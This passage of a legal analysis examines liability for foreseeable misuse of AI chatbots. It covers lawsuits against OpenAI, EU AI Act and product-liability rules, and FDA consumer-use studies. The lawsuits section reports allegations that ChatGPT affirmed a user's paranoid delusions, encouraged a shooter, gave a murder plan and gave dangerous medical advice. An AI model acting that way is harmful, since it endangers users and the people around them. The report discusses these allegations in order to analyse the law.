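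OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss *Lyons* or pause it until the state case was over. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. He also wrote that OpenAI and the other defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" about when federal courts must defer to state courts.

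This ruling decided which court should hear the case, but one of Seeborg's reasons bears on foreseeability. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and that the company might have known about the risk of self-harm without knowing about the risk to other people, or the reverse. OpenAI's published figures on suicidal conversations may therefore help Soelberg's estate more than his mother's.

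The allegations about Soelberg also show how little a list of banned uses covers. OpenAI's terms don't bar people who are already paranoid, and such a rule would be useless because people with delusions usually don't recognize them as delusions. Until the violence, Soelberg allegedly used ChatGPT mostly for long conversations about his fears. If ChatGPT is safe only for people who can tell when it is agreeing with something untrue, its safety depends on a condition that Soelberg couldn't meet.

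### When users attack other people

A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the question of what a developer owes to people its users attack. A woman suing on behalf of a victim alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack.

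OpenAI's argument here differs from the one about Adam Raine. It says it couldn't have identified this attack, though it could hardly deny that some of its hundreds of millions of users will plan violence. Under American law, people usually have no duty to warn about another person's crimes unless they have a special relationship with that person or the victim. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court recognized such a duty for therapists whose patients threaten someone, but a therapist has far fewer patients than ChatGPT has users.

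A broad duty to report users would have serious drawbacks. If a system wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of 900 million weekly users each week, the police would receive 9,000 false reports a week, many of them about people who had vented in what they thought was private. But OpenAI has human reviewers for conversations about harming others, so a court might reasonably ask whether its system flagged the gunman's chats and what a reviewer did with them.

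Suing over ChatGPT's replies avoids part of this problem, because a chatbot can refuse to encourage an attack without anyone identifying the user or calling the police. A newer lawsuit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a personalized plan to murder him. If that is true, refusing was an obvious alternative that didn't require OpenAI to know whether she was serious.

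### Relying on health advice

In the health cases, the users allegedly trusted an answer, as many people do. A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers his suit, which he filed in a California state court.

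Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication and that this amounted to practicing medicine without a license.

OpenAI's terms prohibit users from treating output as a substitute for professional advice. If the allegations are true, the pastor broke that condition, but KFF's poll suggests that many others do too. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that his reliance was highly extraordinary, particularly as it has promoted ChatGPT for health questions.

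OpenAI has a better chance of arguing that the pastor shares the blame, especially if his symptoms got worse and he still didn't see a doctor. It could also argue that he would have waited anyway. In the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people without one. But that is an average, and the transcripts could show that ChatGPT talked this man out of going to a hospital.

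### The states say the safety claims were false

State attorneys general have brought cases that mostly avoid arguments about what users did. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The main accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds.

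The states object to specific statements as well as OpenAI's general reputation for safety. They say the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app contributed to a false impression. A 12+ rating also includes 12-year-olds, whom OpenAI's terms exclude. The mismatch may be innocent, since Apple's App Store had a 12+ category for years but no 13+ one. Still, a parent who saw the rating would have no reason to suspect that the terms set a different limit.

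In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office describes OpenAI telling parents that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default. Other advertisements showed it diagnosing crop problems, helping run a family tamale business and fixing cars, and some posts promoted it for managing health care. Florida alleges that these advertisements didn't mention that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

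### Why fine print works differently here

A consumer-protection case depends on whether a company misled people about what it was offering. Most states have laws similar to the federal ban on deceptive practices, which generally covers statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A state suing under these laws usually doesn't need to show that the product had a design defect or caused a particular death, and in many states it doesn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

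OpenAI can argue against Adam Raine's family that he broke its terms of use. Those terms are much less useful against a state suing over an advertisement. If an advertisement leaves parents thinking that ChatGPT is safe for their children, a condition in the terms usually won't correct that impression, because few people read them. The condition may even help the state by showing that the company knew about a limit and left it out of the advertisement.

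The developer of the invented product from earlier advertises a harm rate of 0.1%, which is accurate for people who check the output, but the rate across all users is 0.86%. In an injury lawsuit, the developer could argue that the injured person didn't check. In a deception lawsuit, the state could argue that ordinary buyers would think 0.1% was their own risk. The developer would have a stronger defence if the advertisement gave both figures, or stated the condition as prominently as the 0.1% figure.

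OpenAI has some reasonable defenses. Courts usually allow vague praise that no sensible buyer would treat as a factual promise, and "core to our mission" may qualify as that kind of praise for safety, though a statement that a product keeps teenagers safe by default is more specific. OpenAI could also argue that consumers already know chatbots make mistakes, partly because ChatGPT displays a reminder under the chat box. That argument would help more with claims about accuracy than with claims about teenagers' safety, which the reminder doesn't mention.

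OpenAI said after the October suits that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also asked for industry-wide policies. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and far fewer states joined than the 42 in the 2023 litigation against Meta, so there isn't yet a national consensus behind the suits.

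These cases could still be expensive. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 100,000 misled Floridians as a violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that Florida also wants an order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. Misuse is still relevant to part of the Florida case, because the state also brought negligence and strict liability claims.

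### What no court has decided

As of early December 2026, there was no reported decision on any of these questions:

- whether discussing suicide with a chatbot, or lying to it to get around a refusal, is misuse that its developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen
- whether breaking an age limit or another term of use counts as misuse in a product claim, or only as evidence of the user's own fault
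- whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths or injuries in these lawsuits
- whether a chatbot's developer has a duty to protect or warn people whom its users may attack
- whether OpenAI's safety claims and age ratings were deceptive.

Whether ChatGPT is a product under California law is also unsettled. In its filings in the coordinated cases, OpenAI calls it "a software-based service". The National Law Review points to two earlier social media rulings that took different approaches. In 2023 a California state judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the state looked at each disputed feature separately. If Schulman follows the first approach, the plaintiffs could lose their strict liability claims before anyone argues about CACI 1245. They would still have their negligence claims, in which a jury could consider how foreseeable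 the harm was and how the user behaved.

The plaintiffs may also have trouble showing exactly what OpenAI should have built instead. The National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how little developers understand about why a model chooses particular words. But a separate system could make the product safer without that understanding, by ending a conversation or bringing in a human reviewer after repeated warning signs. The plaintiffs can request OpenAI's internal records to find out whether this was feasible.

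A jury verdict in one of the San Francisco cases wouldn't bind other courts, but a published appeals decision would generally bind California's trial judges. Murphy's order sends any appeals in the group to the First Appellate District. OpenAI could settle first, as Character.AI did.

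## What does European law require about foreseeable misuse?

The European Union has written foreseeable misuse into its legislation, so courts there don't have to decide from old cases about other products whether it matters. The AI Act sets rules that companies must follow before any injury happens, and regulators can fine those that don't. The new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. But the AI Act's main duties on misuse apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a company has a lot of control over whether its product counts as one.

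### How the AI Act defines misuse

The Act calls a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name a "provider". An organization that uses the system, or a person who uses it for work, is a "deployer". In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can therefore include a condition on how users behave in the intended purpose, for example by specifying that a radiologist checks every result from a tool that reads X-rays.

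Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside an AI system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior. Recital 65, one of the explanatory notes that help courts interpret the EU AI Act, describes such behavior as "readily predictable". If busy radiologists will predictably stop checking the system's results, the provider has to consider the consequences.

### Duties for high-risk systems

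An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Annex I lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment.

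Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must estimate the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider therefore can't choose a warning over a feasible design change just because the warning is cheaper.

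The article probably requires providers to act on foreseeable misuse as well as study it, but the wording leaves some room for argument. One clause requires measures against the risks of intended use and doesn't mention misuse, so a provider could claim that it only has to study misuse. However, a later clause covers all the risks the provider has evaluated, and Recital 65 refers to measures against misuse. The recital adds that providers shouldn't need "specific additional training for the high-risk AI system" to deal with misuse. It's unclear whether this means retraining the model or teaching people to use it.

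Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It also requires providers to test whether the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, but a provider could arguably pass these tests without observing any misuse. The article does not require providers to measure a compliance rate, but they must evaluate risks that appear in monitoring data after release, and these could include users ignoring a condition.

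Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions that deployers can understand and that describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow those instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In a hospital or a bank, a condition on how users behave can therefore become a legal duty. These duties don't cover personal, non-professional use, which the definition of a deployer excludes.

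Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, under foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system relied on permission prompts like those in Anthropic's tester study, where people approved most of the dangerous commands, its provider would have trouble claiming that the oversight was effective.

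Making users aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. Most people who click through permission prompts presumably know they should read them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether training materials mention automation bias, but not whether a nurse remains aware of it at the end of a night shift.

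### What applies now

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed them by more than a year for Annex III uses and by a year for Annex I products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Definitions and the original list of banned practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
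| December 2, 2026 | Ban on "nudification" systems |
| December 2, 2027 | Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 for Annex III uses, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | The same articles for Annex I products, such as medical devices |

Lawmakers said they delayed the duties partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out by then. Systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Chatbots may not stay exempt for long, because developers update them so often.

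### Can a provider avoid the duties by banning high-risk uses?

Under the Act's wording, it seems a provider could easily avoid the high-risk classification by banning the uses listed in Annex III. The annex covers systems intended for those uses, the provider decides what its system is intended for, and foreseeable misuse is by definition outside that purpose. A chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because thousands of recruiters paste job applications into it.

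The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Banning a use in the terms of use wouldn't be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The provider would have to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

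Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that requiring human review doesn't avoid the duties either, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Anthropic's usage policy allows people to use Claude to rank job applicants if a qualified person reviews the result, so under the draft, Anthropic would seem to have included a high-risk use in Claude's intended purpose. OpenAI's usage policies raise a similar problem, since they ban automating high-stakes decisions only when no human reviews them.

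A provider that bans a use everywhere and never promotes it could probably avoid the duties, even if most of its customers ignore the ban. This is a serious gap for a safety claim that depends on users obeying the ban. But a rule based only on what users do would also have problems. People can rank job applicants with a spreadsheet, for example, and that shouldn't make every spreadsheet program high-risk.

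The Commission published the guidelines in draft on May 19. They aren't binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect them to influence regulators, as they write in *AI Act Update*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, and a provider could argue there that failing to exclude a use isn't the same as intending it.

When a ban does protect the provider, the duties may fall on its customer. Under Article 25, a business becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to screen job applicants, but someone at a company does it anyway. The company might then have the duties of a high-risk system's provider without realizing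 it, which one lawyer calls a "massive time bomb".

The original provider normally has to help the new provider, for example by explaining known ways the system can fail. Under the amended Act, the original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that customers mustn't turn its system into a high-risk one. If Microsoft had specified this, it could refuse to help, and the customer would have to assess a model it can't inspect.

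### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Providers must document the tasks a model is meant to perform and its acceptable-use policy. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter lists four risks that providers of the most capable models must always consider: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also have to look for other systemic risks and write scenarios of how the harm could happen. Their tests should reflect how people are likely to use the model and how a skilled misuser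 would draw out its abilities. Safeguards should withstand attempts to get around them, so a provider couldn't rely on its usage policy alone.

The Code focuses on large-scale harm, so bad advice to someone about a rash is unlikely to count. A systemic risk also has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a developer could point out that weaker models give bad health advice too.

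The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption that they do. European Parliament Research notes that only official standards can create that presumption, and that as of October the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models.

### The Product Liability Directive

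Since the 1980s, European consumers have been able to sue makers of defective products without proving negligence. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the old rules and explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a recent correction changed this date from December 9.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use as well as its instructions and presentation. The directive's recitals extend foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's loss of concentration or the predictable behavior of children. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a European court to treat a teenager who entered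 a false birth date as an unforeseeable user.

Under the recitals, warnings also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" may affect how much safety people expect, but it wouldn't excuse a dangerous design.

Article 13 lets courts reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A third party's conduct doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. Under that rule, if the car in the Florida Autopilot case was defective and helped cause the crash, Tesla would owe the victims their full losses, not just a third. It could then try to recover some of the money from the driver.

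Companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability (Article 15), so OpenAI's liability cap wouldn't apply to a covered injury. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It might cover someone whose AI agent deletes their family photos, but it doesn't cover a business whose agent deletes its customer database.

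Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new rights to evidence and rebuttable presumptions that help injured people prove their claims. For instance, a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a provider that ignored foreseeable misuse could therefore find it harder to defend against an injury claim.

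Chatbot developers may still have a defence in cases about bad advice, but the injured person seems to have the better argument. An Austrian newspaper once told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on. The new directive's recitals still exclude pure information, such as the content of an e-book, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are pure information too. But chatbot software generates its answers itself, whereas a printed newspaper only carries advice that someone else wrote.

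Each member state must pass a law by December 9, 2026 to put the directive into effect. About a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some will probably be late. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

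### The nudification ban

The ban that took effect on December 2 depends much less on what the provider says its system is for. It covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces both bans to the member states' negotiating position in March 2026, two months after the Grok episode.

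A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to make such material. Even if it isn't, the provider still breaks the ban when both of these are true:

- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification
- the provider doesn't have reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that it observes or hears about.

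Usage restrictions can be one safeguard, alongside filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse, and checking its output. They would hardly ever be enough alone, because the law also requires technical measures. According to the recitals, safeguards must demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. A provider that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

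Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, according to comments published by the Council of the EU (2026). The final version is fairly narrow. It doesn't cover partly nude pictures that hide intimate parts, so many of Grok's bikini pictures of adults would probably have been legal under it. It also doesn't cover a man who uses AI to undress a neighbor in a photo for his own use, because he isn't a deployer, so prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law.

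Developers of downloadable models will probably argue about what counts as significant technical modification. Retraining a model on thousands of explicit images presumably counts. Adding a small file that someone else has trained can take minutes, and it's much less clear whether that counts.

### Is "foreseeable" too open?

Companies complain that foreseeability has no clear limit when a product can do almost anything. Unlike a drill maker, a chatbot developer can't list all the likely misuses of its product, and after an accident almost any use may look foreseeable. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) says the concept of intended purpose is an awkward fit for ChatGPT and Copilot, which have no single purpose. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) adds that the definition of foreseeable misuse doesn't explain whether the provider, the deployer or someone else decides the intended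 purpose.

The second complaint is weaker, because Article 3 refers to the use intended "by the provider". The worry about hindsight is more serious. Article 9 helps a little by excluding risks that a provider can't reasonably reduce. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for keeping the Act's requirements proportionate.

Large developers also know a lot about how people use their products. OpenAI was able to estimate how many users show signs of suicidal intent, so it can presumably find out how many ask about medication. A small company launching its first chatbot has no such records, so it would be harsh to expect the same foresight from it.

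A sensible test of whether a use is foreseeable has to consider how bad the harm is as well as how common the use is. If regulators called a use foreseeable only once 1% of users did it in a given week, they would exclude conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, which OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users have each week. A test that also considers harm is less clear than a fixed cutoff, so it leaves companies with some uncertainty.

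### A chatbot that forbids medical use

Suppose a company launches a general chatbot in the EU in 2029, after all these rules have taken effect. Its terms forbid medical use, but many people ask it about their symptoms anyway, as about a third of American adults do with chatbots. The legal result depends partly on whether the company's marketing matches its terms.

| Rule | Nothing promotes medical use | Advertisements show it diagnosing rashes |
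|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Probably don't apply | Probably apply, if the chatbot counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| AI Act, general-purpose model duties | Apply to the underlying model, but bad advice to individuals probably isn't a systemic risk | Same |
| Product Liability Directive | Medical use is still foreseeable, so an injured user can sue | Same, and the advertisements raise the safety people can expect |
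| Nudification ban | Doesn't cover medical advice | Same |

If the marketing is consistent, the company has no duty under Article 9 to study the medical questions it knows people are asking. If the advertisements make the chatbot high-risk, the company has to look for design changes before relying on a warning. For example, it might have the chatbot tell anyone who describes chest pain to call an ambulance. A clinic that used the chatbot would have to follow the company's instructions for using it, but a patient at home wouldn't.

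Suppose a user with chest pain asks the chatbot what to do, and it tells him to rest. He waits two days and suffers heart damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. He can sue under the directive whether or not the company promoted medical use, and the ban on such use in its terms doesn't limit what he can recover. He still has to show that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that he would have gone to the hospital if it had answered properly. The company will argue that the chatbot's answer was only information.

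Even if he proves his claim, the company can argue that he was careless to wait while the pain got worse. A court that put his loss at €100,000 and his share of the fault at 30% might award him €70,000. The deduction depends on national law, so a user in France and one in Poland could receive different amounts for the same injury.

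## How do drug and device regulators test whether people follow instructions?

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a provider to measure how often users meet a condition. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter usually has to measure something close to that. Without a doctor to decide whether the drug suits the patient, its safety depends on customers using it correctly, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants evidence that they will read the label, work out whether it applies to them and take the right dose.

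### Three tests

In a label comprehension study, people read the proposed label and answer questions with the label still in front of them. Many of the questions concern invented people, such as a pregnant woman who wants to take the drug. A guess would be right half the time, so the interviewer also asks people to explain their answers. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer pick it to sound responsible.

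The company sets a pass mark in advance for each important message, often 90%. To pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to reach that mark. In a study of 475 people, this means about 93% must answer correctly. The FDA also wants about a third of participants to have limited literacy, which it defines as reading at or below an eighth-grade level.

The FDA warns that these results "do not predict consumer behavior". People may understand that a drug is unsafe with liver disease and still think their own is too mild to count. A self-selection study therefore asks people whether the drug is okay for them personally. The interviewer takes a medical history only afterwards, because asking about someone's liver first would prompt them to look for the liver warning. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) also rejects the decision to buy as a substitute,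 since people may decline a drug because of its price.

There are several ways to score the answers. The table shows how FDA reviewers classified 1,772 people who considered Opill, a daily contraceptive pill.

| | Suitable for the pill | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was okay for them | 1,483 | 67 |
| Didn't say it was okay | 197 | 25 |

Overall, 85% of these people chose correctly, and 96% of those who said yes to the pill were suitable. But only 27% of the unsuitable people (25 of 92) turned it down. A good average can hide failures in the cases that matter, as it can with compliance rates. The FDA usually cares most about the unsuitable people, and its typical pass mark is 90% for them, compared with 85% for everyone.

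In an actual-use study, people take the drug home, often after buying it with their own money. Researchers record whether they take it on schedule, stop when the label says to, and have side effects. There is usually no control group. The company and the FDA discuss acceptable error rates beforehand, but the briefing document on Opill that FDA (2023) prepared for its advisers describes these rates as targets that a drug can miss and still be approved.

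### Mevacor: the wrong customers

Merck tried three times between 2000 and 2007 to get approval to sell low-dose lovastatin, a cholesterol drug it sold as Mevacor, without a prescription. The last application was for men aged 45 or older and women aged 55 or older who had moderately high cholesterol and one other risk factor for heart disease. The FDA's outside advisers generally agreed that the drug was safe and effective, but they doubted that the right people would take it, since customers can't feel high cholesterol the way they can feel a headache.

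In its second attempt to have lovastatin approved for over-the-counter sale, Merck presented an actual-use study. An FDA reviewer, quoted in Public Citizen's *Testimony on Public Health Dangers of Prescription-to-OTC Switch of Lovastatin (Mevacor)*, found that over 80% of participants did not correctly judge whether the drug was right for them. Only 484 users chose correctly at first, and only 68 of them did so without a doctor's input. According to MDedge's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch*, the advisers didn't expect ordinary shoppers to consult doctors as much as the study's users had. They voted 20–3 against over-the-counter sale in January 2005.

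Merck then rewrote the label and ran a self-selection study called SELECT in a simulated shop. MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin* reports that 473 of the 662 people who saw one version of the label (71.5%) chose correctly. Of those 473, 439 correctly said the drug wasn't for them, and only 34 correctly said it was.

Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the switch, looked only at the people who decided to buy the drug. His *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter* cited an FDA reviewer's finding that 75% of them were unsuitable. Some already had heart disease and planned to replace their prescription cholesterol drug with Mevacor. For most of them, Mevacor would have been weaker.

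The researchers who ran SELECT considered it a success. Brass, Vassil and colleagues (2008), in *Can Consumers Self-Select for Appropriate Use of an Over-the-Counter Statin?*, reported that among people who thought the drug was right for them, 82% were correct about the age rule, 36% about the cholesterol rule and 82% about the rule on other risk factors. A suitable customer had to meet all three rules, so at most 36% of these people were suitable. The researchers had a point that some mistakes matter less than others, since someone with cholesterol slightly outside the range may come to little harm. Almost 90% of the women under 55 also correctly said the drug wasn't for them.

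In December 2007 the advisers voted 11–2 that SELECT didn't show customers could choose appropriately, and 10–2 against approval, with one abstention. One of the two supporters argued that statins are very safe and that many people who need them don't get them. The FDA refused the application the next month.

### Opill: the implausible diaries

Opill had a long safety record, since the FDA had first approved the same pill for prescription use in 1973. The main worry was that women might take it at a different time each day, which may stop it from working because it contains no estrogen.

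In a comprehension study of 477 people, seven of the 14 key messages about the pill fell short of the 90% target. Some participants confused the rule for women who have had breast cancer (don't use it) with the rule for other cancers (ask a doctor first).

The FDA found that only 25 of 92 unsuitable people turned the pill down. The company disputed this and counted 66 of 78, or 85%, which still missed the target. The two sides disagreed about who was medically unsuitable, and the company counted people as having turned the pill down if they said it was okay for them but then didn't buy it. The study also gave people no chance to leave, ask a doctor and come back, so it couldn't measure how many would have asked a doctor before taking the first tablet.

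The results were much better in a separate study of 206 women with current or past breast cancer. By the FDA's count, 95% correctly said the pill wasn't for them, which met the target. But these women knew they weren't going to get the pill, and only 5% had limited literacy.

In the actual-use study, 883 people took the pill for up to 24 weeks and recorded each dose in an electronic diary. FDA reviewers found that 261 of them, or 30%, had reported taking more tablets than they had received. The results depend heavily on how the analysis treats those people.

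| Measure | Target for lower bound | Company's result | Without the 261 | Counting the 261 as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which people took the pill | 85% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| People who took it on at least 85% of days | 85% | 85% | 83% | 59% |
| Doses taken at about the same time as the previous one | 80% | 96% | 95% | 64% |

These figures leave out days with no diary entry. The second measure missed its target even by the company's count, because the lower bound was 82%.

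The diary's design probably caused much of the problem. The company paid participants for each day they filled it in, whether or not they had taken a tablet. Anyone who reported taking one was asked up to four times whether they had taken another. Participants could also keep filling in the diary after their tablets ran out. Karen Murry, the FDA official who wrote the decision, thought people had over-reported rather than swallowed several tablets a day. But she noted in *Decisional Memorandum* (Murry, 2023) that 39% of the other participants had also reported more than one tablet on at least one day, so removing the 261 doesn't make the remaining diaries reliable.

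NCHR's *Testimony at the FDA Advisory Committee Hearing on OTC Access to Norgestrel* argued that the diaries gave reason to doubt the actual-use data. FDA reviewers had written much the same. The advisers still voted 17–0 that the pill's benefits outweighed its risks, according to its owner, Perrigo (2023). The FDA approved the pill for over-the-counter sale in July 2023.

Murry's reasoning depended on what people would use otherwise. In the original trials, about 2.3 in every 100 women became pregnant per year of use. The actual-use study suggested a rate of 4.4, with a wide margin of error, and the rate in everyday use might be 7 or somewhat more. Contraceptives already sold without a prescription, such as condoms and spermicides, have rates of 14 to 28. About a third of the participants had been using no contraception, which leads to pregnancy within a year for about 85% of women. Opill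 would therefore prevent many pregnancies even if people took it carelessly.

Mevacor's supporters made a similar argument about untreated high cholesterol, but most people who wanted to buy the drug weren't the people it was meant for. Most Opill buyers were suitable, and the mistakes were concentrated in a small group. One could argue that the studies hardly mattered, because the advisers said they had relied mainly on clinical experience and earlier research. But Murry called the diary problem the hardest part of the decision, and the FDA now expects companies to show that people can fill in a diary correctly before the main study starts.

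### When a label isn't enough

Until recently, the FDA could approve a drug for nonprescription sale only if its label alone gave customers enough information. The FDA's rule *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (December 2024) now lets a company add a safeguard that helps the right people choose the drug or use it properly, such as a screening questionnaire that customers must pass before they can buy it. The company must operate the safeguard as approved and report to the FDA when it fails.

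An online questionnaire might have helped Mevacor, because the software applies the eligibility rules and customers only need to enter the right facts. In a six-month study described in the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024), 1,196 people used a web application to find out whether they qualified for a nonprescription statin. More than 90% qualified appropriately, closely matching clinicians' assessments. Citeline's *In AstraZeneca-Sponsored Study, Digital App Corrects OTC Statin Self-Selection Problem* reports over 95% agreement in an earlier study funded by the drug's maker.

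Customers can still enter false information. Someone who badly wants the drug could try again with a lower cholesterol reading, just as a child can try again with an earlier birth date. The 2024 study also provides little evidence about people who struggle with forms, because only 4.1% of its participants had limited literacy.

### Testing how people handle a device

The FDA lists a fourth kind of consumer study, the human factors study, which examines how people interact with the product. These studies are standard for medical devices that could cause serious harm if used wrongly. The manufacturer lists every step in using the device and identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could seriously harm someone if a user did them wrongly or skipped them. It tries early versions on small groups and fixes what goes wrong. Then it tests the final design in realistic conditions on people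 like the real users, who get no help.

The test usually involves simulated use, in which a person might inject a pad instead of a leg, perhaps with an alarm sounding or a clock running. The FDA's 2016 guidance on the subject recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses, patients and family members. Observers record each error and near miss, then ask the person what happened.

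Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If 10% of users make a particular mistake, a group of 15 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% make it, the chance is 14%. For this reason, device tests have no pass mark like the 90% for drug labels. Instead, the manufacturer has to explain each serious error and show that it has fixed the cause or can't reasonably reduce the risk further.

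The FDA calls mistakes in using a device "use errors" rather than "user errors", because the design may be the cause. For example, frightened people using adrenaline injectors for severe allergies have held them upside down and injected their own thumbs. Manufacturers can help more by making the two ends look and feel different and covering the needle than by printing a sterner warning, because someone whose child can't breathe won't read it carefully.

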